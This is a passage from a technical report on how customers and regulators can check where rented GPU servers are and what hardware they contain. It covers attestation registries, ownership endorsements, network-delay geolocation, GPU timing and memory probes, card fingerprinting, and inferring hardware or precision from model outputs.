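Smaller hosts such as OVH, Leaseweb and OpenMetal had no equivalent when the survey appeared. For them, a group of companies set up the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which keeps a shared registry of machines and checks the machines itself. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists members including Secret Network, Phala, Oasis and Flashbots, and nearly all the listed members are blockchain companies.

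| | Google's registry | Proof of Cloud Alliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines covered | Google's own Intel TDX servers | Intel and AMD servers at various hosts |
| Who checks an entry | Google | Several members, who each sign it |
| What a lookup returns | The region, and the date of the last certificate provisioning | Whether the machine is approved, its identifier and a short label |

The alliance held its first checking ceremony at Devconnect, a conference for Ethereum developers. zkVerify (2025), a member, reports that the participants attested five machines at OVH and Leaseweb. They sent random challenges, verified the TDX evidence as it arrived and compared hashes of the results. These steps make it hard for one member to add a false entry, but they don't establish where the machines were, because a server in a basement could answer the same challenges. zkVerify says that members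 also use audits and facility visits, and the location claim depends on the visits.

The members' independence matters, as it does for Akash's auditors. Phala, for example, runs its own cloud service on machines of this kind, so it benefits when they are approved. Members who all need one another's approval may grant it too easily.

What an outsider can confirm is less clear. zkVerify describes the registry as open for anyone to inspect, and Phala advertises that anyone can confirm the physical location of every server. The Ritual survey found that the registry had no public search interface and that only the lowest of three planned levels, which relies on human witnesses, was working. The second level would use Data Center Execution Assurance, and the third would monitor machines continuously.

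The sample answer in Secret Network's *Attestation Verification Commands* contains two "true" values, the label "scrt", and the machine's identifier, but no city, building or host. A customer can learn from it that the alliance has approved the machine, but has to take the members' word for where the machine is.

Phala also promises that relocated hardware can be detected and revoked "immediately". But a processor's identifier moves with it, so the lookup gives the same answer until someone notices and reports the move. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a list of revoked machines, which overrides the list of approved ones. According to its *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server*, the revocation list is fixed when the server program is built. A new revocation therefore takes effect only after the people running the servers install a new build.

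### How a relay gets past a registry

Looking up an identifier does not stop a relay. A dishonest provider could rent one small confidential virtual machine from Google and forward each customer's nonce to it, while running the customer's work on a server in the provider's basement. The evidence that comes back would be fresh and genuine, and the lookup would correctly identify a Google machine.

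The customer can prevent this by using a connection tied to the attested machine, as described earlier, so that the provider can pass messages along but can't read or answer them. The customer also has to check the measurements, because otherwise the software in that virtual machine could forward the decrypted work to the basement. According to the alliance's documentation, its signed results don't replace the customer's own checks of the nonce and the software.

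Both registries list processors, so a lookup covers the eight H200s only if a composite check has tied them to the listed processor.

### Intel's ownership endorsements

Google's registry works only for Google's machines, so a customer who uses five clouds would need five different tools. Intel has proposed a common format, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, which is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Any owner of Intel servers could use it.

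Each processor has a permanent identifier, and each server generates an instance identifier when it first starts. A factory reset replaces the instance identifier. Flashbots explains how an owner connects the two. The owner records the permanent identifiers of the processors it buys. When a server first starts, Intel signs a manifest that links the server's instance identifier to the processors inside it. The owner checks those processors against its records and signs an endorsement for that instance identifier. Later, a verifier finds the same identifier in the server's attestation and adds the owner's name to the verification result.

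*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) allows a server's owner, a cloud provider or a fleet manager to sign a platform ownership endorsement. Intel doesn't sign the endorsement or check who owns the server, so a verifier needs its own list of signers it trusts.

A machine's owner may not be the only party with physical access to it. If a neocloud keeps its servers in a colocation company's hall, the endorsement would name the neocloud, but the colocation company's staff can also enter the hall. The owner's name also doesn't establish where the machine is, since one company may have halls in several countries.

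The larger weakness is that an endorsement can remain valid after a server leaves the building. The owner is supposed to reset a server before selling it, which gives it a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless. But Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed server without resetting it. The server would keep passing verification from its new location until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. A thief could do the same with a stolen server.

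Bronk and colleagues require each endorsement to have an expiry date, because it has no built-in way to be revoked, and they advise owners to keep the period short. Yet Intel's own tool sets it to five years by default. A server endorsed in December 2026 and stolen a month later might keep passing until late 2031, unless the signer's certificates expired first or the verifier learned of the theft some other way. Reissuing endorsements every month would cut the time a stolen server could keep passing to a few weeks, but the owner would have to sign one for each server every month, since the format doesn't allow batches.

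An endorsement also does not cover the hypervisor, but Data Center Execution Assurance does. Rezabek and colleagues suggest using both, with Intel's scheme to identify the owner's fleet and their own to check the software on each host. A customer with an ordinary contract with a large cloud provider probably needs only Intel's scheme.

As of July 2026, the scheme was a specification with some early tools. Bronk and colleagues' document is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard, and it expires in January 2027 unless they renew it. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first release of the tool for making endorsements. That release extracts the identifiers from a server's certificates and attestations, the step before signing.

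Intel plans to eventually include endorsements in the attestation, so that customers don't have to fetch them separately. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that this plan slows adoption, because an operator who builds a system for separate endorsements now may have to scrap it later. The survey found no announcement of a similar plan for AMD's processors.

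### Measuring distance by network delay

All these arrangements depend on somebody's word about where the machine is. Network delay provides evidence about location that doesn't, because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer at a known place sends a message and gets a reply after time *t*, the machine that replied is at a distance *d* of at most

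d ≤ ½ × t × 200 km/ms

The half is there because the signal has to travel both ways. For a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, the limit is ½ × 0.79 × 200 = 79 kilometres. The real distance is usually shorter, since cables don't run straight and routers take time to pass messages on. (A radio link can carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, which would raise the limit to about 118 kilometres, so the formula assumes that most of the route is ordinary fibre.)

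One measurement places the machine inside a circle. Measurements from several places give several circles, and the machine must be where they all overlap, so a claimed location outside even one circle is false.

Alpay and Alpay tried this in 2026 on the rented machine whose declared site was Sofia. The machine sent signals to 48 reference points and got usable answers from 30. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, corresponding to a round trip of about 32 milliseconds. The test rejected 9 of 10 false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but wrongly accepted Reykjavik. Alpay and Alpay report 9 of 11, but their list of false locations includes Sofia itself.

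The method couldn't confirm that the machine was in Bulgaria because it couldn't distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik. Alpay and Alpay relied instead on two other clues: a nearby network node with the code SOF and an IP address belonging to the Bulgarian company Vivacom. Both are consistent with the declared location, but they describe the machine's internet connection, which a provider can route through another country.

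Their test of a B200 went much better because they reversed the direction and had 169 probes contact the machine. The probes belong to RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world. Alpay and Alpay discarded one probe because its delay was impossibly short for its registered position, which was evidently wrong. Measurements from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed site and ruled out all 11 false locations. The 0.79 milliseconds in the example above came from the nearest probe. The measurements are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

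The result depends on having a probe nearby. For a V100 elsewhere, 167 probes also rejected all 11 false locations, but the smallest circle had a radius of 298 kilometres, and the measurements matched the declared site only to within 270 kilometres. That is precise enough to tell continents apart, but often not countries. Even a 79-kilometre circle around a probe in Sofia would reach into Serbia.

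### What delay can and cannot rule out

A provider can add delay but can't remove it. Holding back every reply by 10 milliseconds would add 1,000 kilometres to the radius of every circle. So a short delay is evidence that a machine is near the probe, but a nearby machine can also produce a long delay. A regulator enforcing rules about where chips may go therefore can't use long delays to establish that a chip is outside a forbidden country, and would have to require the provider to show that it is inside a permitted one. If the delays don't confirm the declared site, the provider should have to explain why, since otherwise it could avoid the test by delaying its replies.

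The method also needs accurate positions for the probes, which the people hosting them declare themselves. One wrong position among 169 was easy to spot, but a provider that placed several probes near its real site and registered them elsewhere might be able to skew the calculation, particularly in a region with few other probes.

Relays are the most serious problem. A provider could put a cheap server in Sofia to answer the probes and forward the customers' jobs to GPUs in another country. The delays would be genuine, but they would show only that something in Sofia had answered.

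Alpay and Alpay argue that their timing fingerprint of the GPU closes this gap, because a stand-in machine could not reproduce the original card's fingerprint. Their experiments don't quite establish that. The probes measured the delay to a network port on the machine, not to the GPU, and the fingerprint was a separate measurement stored in the same certificate. The cheap server could therefore answer the probes itself and forward the GPU test to the distant machine. The extra tenth of a second would be hard to notice in a full sweep of the GPU's memory, which took about 2.5 seconds.

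A better test would time a reply that only the attested machine can give. The confidential virtual machine could create a signing key and include the public half in its attestation. A nearby probe would then send a nonce and time how long the signature takes to return. A stand-in server couldn't produce the signature, and forwarding the nonce to another country would take too long. Each millisecond spent signing adds 100 kilometres of uncertainty to the distance, so the machine would need to sign in about a tenth of a millisecond to keep the added uncertainty to 10 kilometres.

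A provider who had extracted the processor's attestation key could still defeat this test by forging an attestation for the cheap server in Sofia, which would then sign the nonces on time.

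## Testing the accelerator from inside a rented job

A customer who can't get a signed report from a GPU can still run programs on it and see how it behaves. This needs only an ordinary login and works on both consumer and data-centre cards. Since the provider may control the driver and the operating system, a good test requires a result that the provider could not produce in time without the promised hardware.

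### Puzzles with a time limit

Some problems take a lot of computing to solve but almost none to check. In a common version, the checker sends a nonce, and the machine has to find a number such that the hash of the two together starts with a set number of zero bits. The only known method is to try one number after another. If the hash must start with 24 zero bits, about one number in 16.8 million works, but checking a proposed answer takes a single hash. Cryptocurrency miners solve the same kind of puzzle, called "proof of work".

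io.net's hourly check uses a puzzle like this, which can keep a supplier's device busy for up to 15 minutes. A wrong answer or a timeout means failure. The check also covers the amount of memory, because a cheaper card may hash about as fast as a better one.

A device without a GPU would fail the puzzle test. Puzzles are less reliable for distinguishing GPU models, because solving times depend heavily on luck. A machine that makes R attempts a second, each with a probability p of success, needs 1/(Rp) seconds on average, but individual times follow an exponential distribution. A card with half the promised speed finishes within the promised card's average time on 39% of puzzles, while the promised card does so on only 63%. io.net warns suppliers that a correctly configured device can occasionally fail by chance.

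Using many puzzles reduces the effect of luck. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, recommend at least 20 and give a rule for the total time S. Leaving aside an allowance for network delay, the machine passes if

S ≤ χ²(2n, 1 − α) / 2λ

where n is the number of puzzles, λ is how many the promised card solves per second on average, and α is the accepted risk of rejecting an honest card. χ² stands for a value from the chi-squared distribution, which statisticians look up in a table. With 20 puzzles and a risk of 5%, the rule allows 39% more than the expected time. A card with half the promised speed would then pass about 7% of the time, but one with 80% of the promised speed would pass about 72% of the time. Bringing that down to 5% would take roughly 220 puzzles.

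### Tests that fill the memory

The H100 and the H200 share a chip design, so their puzzle times could be close. Memory is easier to tell apart, because the H100 has 80 gigabytes and the H200 has 141. A customer can fill 130 gigabytes with random data, which nobody can compress, and then request a hash that depends on pieces from all over the dataset. An H100 would have to keep at least 50 gigabytes elsewhere, such as in the server's main memory, and fetching that data would take longer.

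Chutes, a platform that runs AI models on machines belonging to anonymous "miners", checks a GPU's speed and memory in one test, "Proof of Consecutive VRAM Work" (VRAM is the GPU's own memory). The GPU performs a chain of matrix multiplications, and Chutes judges the card's speed and available memory from the time taken and the pattern of memory access. The test takes only diagonal slices of the matrices to limit the data it has to transfer.

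Chutes also derives an encryption key from a random challenge and the GPU's identifier, and says this ties the connection to the physical card. But programs normally get that identifier from the driver, so the method depends on Chutes' other checks of the miner's software.

Both operators are describing their own security here. Chutes also keeps the source code of its GPU test private, so outsiders can't easily judge how hard the test would be to fool.

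### Four probes for an untrusted machine

Monfared and colleagues studied what such tests could reveal when nobody can trust either the server or the GPU. They mainly aimed to measure how heavily a GPU is working, so that a regulator could notice undeclared AI workloads, but the same tests are also relevant to a provider's claims about capacity. They ran the tests on a T4 (an older, smaller data-centre card) and an H100.

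| Probe | What the GPU has to do | What mainly limits it | Card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel work | Solve hash puzzles that need a lot of memory | Attempts running at once, and memory speed | T4 |
| Sequential work | Square a number over and over | Time for each step | T4 |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | Tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models | H100 |
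| Memory residency | Hash pieces of a 60-gigabyte random dataset | Whether the data is in the GPU's own memory | H100 |

For the sequential probe, the GPU starts with a number g and squares it T times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N:

y = g^(2^T) mod N

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't shorten the chain. N is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knew them could take a shortcut, so the provider must not choose N.

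The checker can verify y without repeating the squarings. A hash of the inputs determines a prime q, and the GPU returns a proof π, which is g raised to the whole-number part of 2^T / q, mod N. The checker computes r, the remainder when 2^T is divided by q, and confirms that π^q × g^r equals y mod N. On the T4, solving times varied much less than for hash puzzles and grew almost in proportion to T.

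The matrix probe's result can also be checked with little computation. Suppose the GPU returns C as the product of A and B. The checker picks a random vector x of zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx. A wrong product passes each round with a probability of at most one half. Monfared and colleagues use five rounds, so a wrong product has at most about a 3% chance of passing them all. For matrices of this size, the five rounds take roughly 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication. GPUs round their results, so the checker has to accept small differences.

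The provider must not learn x before returning the product. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) used a known x to build a product that was wrong by 50%, by a standard measure of a matrix's size, but still passed the check with that x.

In the memory test, the researchers compared runs with the dataset in the H100's own memory to runs with it in the server's main memory. Across 550 measurements, the timing gap was more than 350 milliseconds, so the two cases were easy to tell apart. The researchers also ran language models alongside the probes. Larger models generally slowed the probes more, and a 72-billion-parameter model caused a visible delay by pushing part of the dataset out of the GPU's memory.

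The three compute probes ran continuously, which raised power use and slowed the customer's model. The memory test ran at random moments, up to two minutes apart, and had almost no effect on power use or the model's speed. However, it kept 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory occupied, which is acceptable before a job starts but awkward during one.

The study gives no pass mark for any particular card, and it didn't measure how often the probes would wrongly flag an honest provider or miss a dishonest one. It also doesn't rule out relays. A second H100 in another city could hold the dataset and answer the challenge, adding perhaps 30 milliseconds of network delay, which is small compared with a gap of 350 milliseconds. Monfared and colleagues accept this because they only want to rule out different GPU models. They also didn't test a dataset spread over neighbouring GPUs, whose NVLink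 connections are much faster than the route to main memory. So when neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy, a correct and timely answer is evidence that hardware of about the right capacity did the work somewhere.

### A map of memory delays

A GPU contains many similar processing units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. They sit at different distances from each part of the memory, so the same read takes slightly longer from some units than from others. Alpay and Alpay use these differences to recognise the chip.

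The test program runs on every unit but lets only one access the memory at a time. Each read returns the address for the next, so reads can't overlap, and the program divides the total time by the number of reads to get the average time per read. Repeating this for different memory locations gives a table with a row for each unit and a column for each location. Times are given in cycles of the chip's clock, each lasting about half a nanosecond.

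The map can identify a chip only if it stays the same while the chip works. Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090, a consumer card, fully loaded for six hours and took 358 maps, about one a minute. The median jitter for a unit was 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay. Every map correlated with the first at more than 0.999.

To identify the model, the program reads 64 locations spread across the main memory. It bypasses the cache, a small fast memory that would hide most of the differences. It then looks for the most natural way to divide the units into two groups.

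| GPU | Processing units | Division found | Correlation between the groups | Extra delay across the divide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 | 80 | None | 0.00 | None |
| H200 | 132 | 66 and 66 | −0.95 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | 74 and 74 | −0.76 | 30 cycles |

A strongly negative correlation means memory close to one group is far from the other. The B200 consists of two chips in one package, and the 74/74 split matches the number of units on each. Reads within a chip took 278 cycles on average, and reads from the other chip took 308, about 15 nanoseconds longer. Alpay and Alpay point out that this difference is 342 times the jitter, though they measured the jitter on the RTX 5090, not the B200.

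These signatures clearly separate the three cards in the table, but each comes from a single rented card. The study covered five GPUs, each a different model, so it can't show how much the signature varies among H200s.

A signature may also fit several models. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, cite earlier measurements in which the A100 and H100 also had a step in delay between two halves of the chip. The A100 has only 108 units, so a customer could still tell it from an H200. An H100 would probably look much more like an H200, so the customer would need the memory test to tell them apart.

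Other kinds of signature have the same problem. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) lists short fingerprints for many combinations of card and software. An RTX 3080, a gaming card, had the same fingerprint as an A40, a data-centre card. The fingerprint of an H100 NVL changed with the software version, so a customer needs reference results for the exact software in use.

### Telling two cards of one model apart

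To notice that a provider has swapped one H200 for another, a customer needs a fingerprint that differs between cards of the same model. Alpay and Alpay report telling two cards apart with 100% accuracy, but the cards were different models, an RTX 5090 with 170 processing units and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. Their classifier assigned each of the 358 units to the card whose other units had the most similar delays. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this difference between products doesn't show that two RTX 5090s differ. To support the claim that cards of the same model differ, they cite two papers on side-channel attacks, in which one program spies on another through shared hardware.

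*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence from a study of how websites could track visitors by their graphics chips. The researchers' code runs in a web browser and times small drawing tasks that keep different parts of the GPU busy. Among ten identical computers with GTX 1650 cards, it picked the right one up to 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Among 23 computers with an older Intel graphics chip, its best result was 63.7%. When the researchers swapped the chips of two computers, the identification followed the chip. Accuracy in Chrome declined slightly over 24 days.

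Alpay and Başaran compared two L40 data-centre cards. The average delays were nearly identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the correlation between the two maps was only 0.63, and a classifier separated the cards every time. One likely reason is that NVIDIA enables 142 of the chip's 144 units, and the disabled pair can differ from card to card. Two cards are too few to show how often a larger group would contain near-matches. The study shares an author with Alpay and Alpay's, so it isn't fully independent support.

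*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) is the most relevant study for the Sofia declaration because it tested 24 rented H200s. In the test, a GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms the fingerprint. The test was run 480 times, at about 2.9 seconds per run. A single run identified the right card 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval that reached down to 98.5%.

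Cards of the same model differ measurably, including H200s. But Tee and Happel's accuracy figure is for picking the closest match among 24 registered cards. Detecting a swap is harder because the replacement may be a card that nobody has registered. The customer then has to decide how different a result must be to indicate a different card, and fingerprints from the same H200 occasionally varied a lot.

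Changes in conditions can also cause false alarms. Tee and Happel haven't yet established whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature. On the L40, the average delay for each unit barely changed during an hour at full load, but the finer details of the delays shifted. A program trained to recognise individual units on an idle card identified only 8.5% of them correctly under load. After Alpay and Başaran retrained it on data from a loaded card, it identified 91.4% correctly. A customer should therefore record the reference fingerprint under conditions similar to those of the later checks.

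### Replayed answers and altered programs

A delay map is a list of numbers, so it is easy to copy. A provider could save the map of a real H200, replace the card, recognise the test program the next time it ran, and return the saved map with a little noise added. That would take some skill, but the provider controls the driver and the test program is public.

Tee and Happel's design makes copying harder. Each run starts from a seed, a number that determines which threads join the race and how long each one waits, so every seed gives a different fingerprint. The verifier records a card's results for many secret seeds in advance, ideally before the card is sold, and later uses each seed only once, so old results are useless to a cheater. Someone could still predict a card's response to a new seed without having the card, and Tee and Happel say that ruling this out would take several rounds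 of attempted attacks. Most customers would also have to rely on results that someone else recorded, since they never had the card in a trusted setting.

A provider could also alter the test program itself. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, tried to detect this on an A100. Their program computes a checksum of its own code while occupying all 108 processing units and as many registers (the chip's fastest storage) as it can. Someone who tampers with it should get the wrong checksum or need extra instructions, which take time. The unaltered program took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the researchers set the detection threshold at 0.4964 seconds. With one extra instruction in the main loop, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds.

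Because the margin is so small, the scheme needs a trusted verifier on the same machine, inside a protected area of an Intel processor. It also requires knowing the exact GPU model and clock speed in advance, and depends on the GPU's driver being trustworthy, so it doesn't suit a customer who doubts the model or the driver. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) describes earlier software-only schemes for ordinary processors as largely heuristic, with no proven limit on how much work a cheater could hide.

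Hashing the results doesn't solve either problem. Alpay and Alpay put hashes of the test program, its settings and a summary of the measurements into a certificate. Anyone can check the hashes and repeat the calculations without a GPU, but the provider could have invented the data, as with Akash's inventory hashes.

Alpay and Başaran say the same about the hashed records in their benchmarking work, where the offline audit doesn't repeat the measurement. They did use the saved seeds from a card that was no longer available to reproduce all 20 of its rounding-error measurements on an H200, within a set tolerance. They could not reproduce its eight speed figures, because speed depends on the individual card and its conditions. A regulator who receives a certificate of timings from a provider therefore needs another reason to believe them, such as having chosen the seed and timed the reply.

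### Running the tests on the Sofia machine

For the Sofia declaration, the customer should test all eight cards at the same time, so that none can stand in for another. Each card would get its own 130 gigabytes of random data, for a total of 1,040 gigabytes, which is more than eight H100s could hold. With every card full, the provider couldn't store one card's data on another. Eight timely answers would be good evidence that the cards had about the promised capacity at that moment, although a relay would still be possible.

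Speed tests need some tolerance. Alpay and Başaran found that two cards of the same model differed in speed by 2.56% in one matrix benchmark, even though their results were bit-identical. If an H200 runs 2% slower than a published figure, that is therefore no reason to suspect a substitution, but running at half speed is, unless heat or a power limit explains it.

The customer could also record eight delay maps at the start of the rental and measure them again at unpredictable times. If the maps stay the same, the job is probably still on the same cards, provided nobody is replaying old results. If one changes abruptly, the provider has probably moved the job or replaced a card, perhaps for an honest reason such as a hardware fault.

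None of these tests checks the firmware or confirms that driver 580.95.05 is unmodified. An altered driver that copied the customer's data to disk could leave the delay maps unchanged and slow the job too little for the customer to notice.

The claim about other tenants is only slightly easier to test. Since a language model on the same GPU slowed Monfared and colleagues' probes, a customer might notice a busy neighbour. A neighbour who was idle or used only the server's CPU would cause no delay. Even if the customer knew that nobody else was using the GPUs, the tests wouldn't show whether another tenant or the provider could read the customer's data. For that, the customer needs a confidential virtual machine and its hardware attestation.

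## Inferring the hardware and software from a model's answers

Someone who only buys access to a model can send prompts and get answers, but can't fill a GPU's memory with random data or map its delays. However, the answers depend slightly on the machine that computes them.

### How rounding can change a word

A GPU adds a long list of numbers by splitting it into groups, adding up the groups in parallel and combining the subtotals. It rounds as it goes, so the total depends on the grouping, which varies with the chip and the software. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller et al., 2026) gives an example that amounts to adding 0.0001 ten thousand times. The exact answer is 1, but an A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 0.99999905.

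A language model computes a huge number of such sums for every word. The sums produce a score for each possible next word, and the inference engine converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how the engine picks the next word. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable word. Above zero, it draws at random, and unlikely words come up more often as the temperature rises.

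At temperature zero, rounding usually doesn't change the output, because one word is well ahead, but it can when two words are nearly tied. Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. "No" led by 62% to 38% on an A100 running SGLang, while "Yes" led by 56% to 44% on an H100 running TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference engine. The GPU may not explain the whole difference, since changing only the engine on the H100 moved "Yes" from 50% to 56%. Once one word changes, the rest of the answer can change too, because the model generates each word based on the ones before it.

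The same machine can also give different answers to the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, sent 1,000 times to the same model and engine at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. To identify hardware from answers, a customer has to separate the differences between machines from this variation.

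### Classifiers trained on output scores

Some services return the model's scores for candidate next words along with the text. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues used these scores to identify the hardware and software. They asked a model to continue a list of random words, which gives many candidates similar scores, and collected the scores of up to 256 candidates at each step. They then trained a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones) on the digits of those scores.

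The main experiment covered 18 combinations of three GPUs (A100, A6000 and L40S), two 16-bit number formats (BF16 and FP16) and three versions of the software for attention, the step in which a model relates words to one another. With 256 requests for each combination, the classifier picked the right one 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. It was always right for the nine BF16 combinations, but right only 64% to 74% of the time for the nine FP16 combinations. An answer with the right GPU but the wrong attention software counted as wrong, so the accuracy for the GPU alone was at least as high as these figures.

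In a more realistic test with SGLang on rented cloud GPUs, the classifier was 99.1% accurate over 16 combinations. With Llama 3.1 70B on four kinds of accelerator, including the H100 and AMD's MI300X, it was 97.3% accurate. However, the researchers didn't use the same number of each accelerator, so the classifier may partly have detected how the work was divided.

All these results are for a model that was included in the classifier's training. When Zhang, Foerster and colleagues trained the classifier on some language models and tested it on others, its accuracy was between 22.7% and 60.3%, where guessing would give 25%. That test covered only four number formats, which are easier to tell apart than GPUs, so identifying the GPU running a model that the classifier wasn't trained on is presumably harder still.

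Using an image-recognition model, the researchers found no difference in output between versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's basic software for running programs on its GPUs. They also couldn't distinguish an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, two cards of the same generation. This suggests the Sofia declaration would be hard to check this way, because the H100 and H200 share a chip design. Neither this study nor Wimbauer and colleagues' tested an H200. A substituted A100 would probably be easier to detect.

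Batch size changed the scores so much that the customer would need separate reference data for each common size. Customers may also get few scores or none. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 11 services in March 2025 and found that four returned no scores and none returned more than the top 20. A provider that does return scores can easily hide the fingerprint by flipping a few random bits.

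### Fingerprints from text alone

Wimbauer and colleagues' method doesn't need scores, so it works through an ordinary chat window. They wrote four sets of prompts, each aimed at a different stage of the engine's processing.

| Task | Prompts | Stage it is meant to expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a string of rare characters in a text and repeat it | 1,700 | Writing an answer word by word |
| Answer a factual question with "Yes" or "No" | 5,000 | Reading the prompt |
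| Find a number in a very long text | 150 | Reading a long prompt in pieces |
| Repeat a sentence or word 100 times | 100 | Reusing stored results |

Researchers built 30 systems from four inference engines, six kinds of attention software and three GPUs (H100, A100 and L4), and ran three small models on them. At temperature zero, their classifiers identified every component of every system with as few as 113 prompts. Identifying the engine took about ten prompts, while identifying the GPU took close to 100.

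The classifiers achieved perfect accuracy on a relatively easy test. They only had to match each pattern of answers to one they had already seen, and the researchers kept every prompt at the same position in its batch, which a customer can't do. When the server used a batch size that wasn't in the training data, the classifiers identified the GPU correctly 97% of the time with one model, 85% with the second and 68% with the third.

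Most chat services run above temperature zero, where random sampling hides part of the pattern. The table gives the average accuracy over the three models.

| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference engine | 25% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| GPU | 33% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

These figures assume that the customer trained the classifiers at the right temperature. When they were trained at the wrong one, their accuracy in identifying the GPU fell to between 34% and 42%, hardly better than guessing.

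The customer also has to know the model and its system prompt (the hidden instructions that a provider places before the customer's own), and has to build a reference system for every combination of hardware and software they want to recognise. This is feasible for an open-weight model on common inference engines, but for a closed model such as GPT-5, probably only the developer could do it.

A dishonest seller could also evade this test easily by recognising its prompts and sending them to a real H100, because few ordinary customers ask for the same sentence 100 times. Cai and colleagues describe this method for well-known exam questions, and it works against any test with recognisable prompts.

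### How much a flag is worth

Suppose 10% of the endpoints sold as H100s actually run on A100s. (An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a model.) At temperature 0.3, the text test identifies the GPU correctly 78% of the time. If its errors are split evenly between the two wrong GPUs, it will report an A100 for 78% of the endpoints that run on A100s and for 11% of those that run on H100s.

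Of 1,000 endpoints, 100 are false and 900 are honest. The test flags 78 of the false ones and 99 of the honest ones, so 78 of the 177 flags, or about 44%, are correct. A marketplace that removed every flagged seller would remove more honest sellers than dishonest ones.

The result depends on how common the fraud is, which nobody knows. The last column below uses the test's average accuracy at temperature 0.9, where it would flag 58% of false endpoints and 21% of honest ones.

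| Endpoints that are false | Chance a flag is right, temperature 0.3 | Chance a flag is right, temperature 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7% | 3% |
| 10% | 44% | 23% |
| 50% | 88% | 73% |

A clean result is more useful. If 10% of endpoints have a substitution, only 22 of the 823 unflagged endpoints have one, so passing the test lowers the chance of a substitution from 10% to about 3%.

Errors in repeated tests probably aren't independent, so running the same test again may add little. Wimbauer and colleagues already combined 50 answers to each prompt to reach 78%, and accuracy levelled off after 10 to 20. An honest H100 endpoint with an unusual batch size may look like an A100 every time anyone tests it. If the errors were independent, two tests would both flag about 61 of the 100 false endpoints and only 11 of the 900 honest ones, so about 85% of the endpoints flagged twice would be false.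 A second test of a different kind would help more than a repeat, and so would asking the provider for hardware attestation.

### Checking the declared precision

Running a model at a lower precision than declared is hard to detect from its answers. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their eight-bit versions. The classifiers' accuracy was between 49% and 52%, no better than chance, though in earlier work such classifiers had told different models apart about 98% of the time. The lower precision also barely changed exam scores. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its eight-bit version 77.8%.

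Comparing answers word for word fails because it flags every provider, including honest ones. Cai and colleagues ran 100 prompts at temperature zero on hosted services and on their own copies of the models, and the answers never matched exactly.

Karvonen and colleagues found a way between the two. Their method uses the fact that an engine's random choices aren't really random, because a seed determines them. To choose a word at temperature T, vLLM in effect adds noise to each candidate's score and takes the highest total:

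z = ℓ + T × g

where ℓ is the model's score for the candidate and g is the noise. If the customer sets the seed, a verifier with a trusted copy of the model can generate the same noise, repeat the calculation and see which word should have won. The test score for each word is

(highest z among all the candidates) − (z of the word the provider returned)

The gap is zero when the provider and the verifier choose the same word, which happened more than 98% of the time on honest systems. Rounding can explain an occasional small gap, but lower precision produces more and larger gaps.

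The researchers averaged the scores over many tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time. With 300 tokens, a sample from a four-bit model scored higher than an honest sample more than 99.9% of the time. It usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a provider that stored only the key-value cache, the model's saved calculations about the conversation, in eight bits. The verifier can run the whole answer through the model at once, so checking it is several times faster than writing it.

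For this test, the verifier has to tolerate differences between GPUs as noise. With one of the three models, the verifier couldn't detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 once it had to accept both A100s and H200s as honest. Running the same model through a different standard program, from Hugging Face, shifted the scores about as much as the eight-bit notes did. Someone therefore has to decide which differences count as honest, and declaring only "BF16" doesn't settle that.

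The largest model in these experiments had 30 billion parameters. To check Llama 3.1 405B, a customer would need a trusted machine about as large as the one in Sofia. Replaying a few thousand tokens should take only a small fraction of an hour, so the rent is unlikely to be a major obstacle. But a customer who rents the machine would be relying on a second provider's declaration to check the first provider's.

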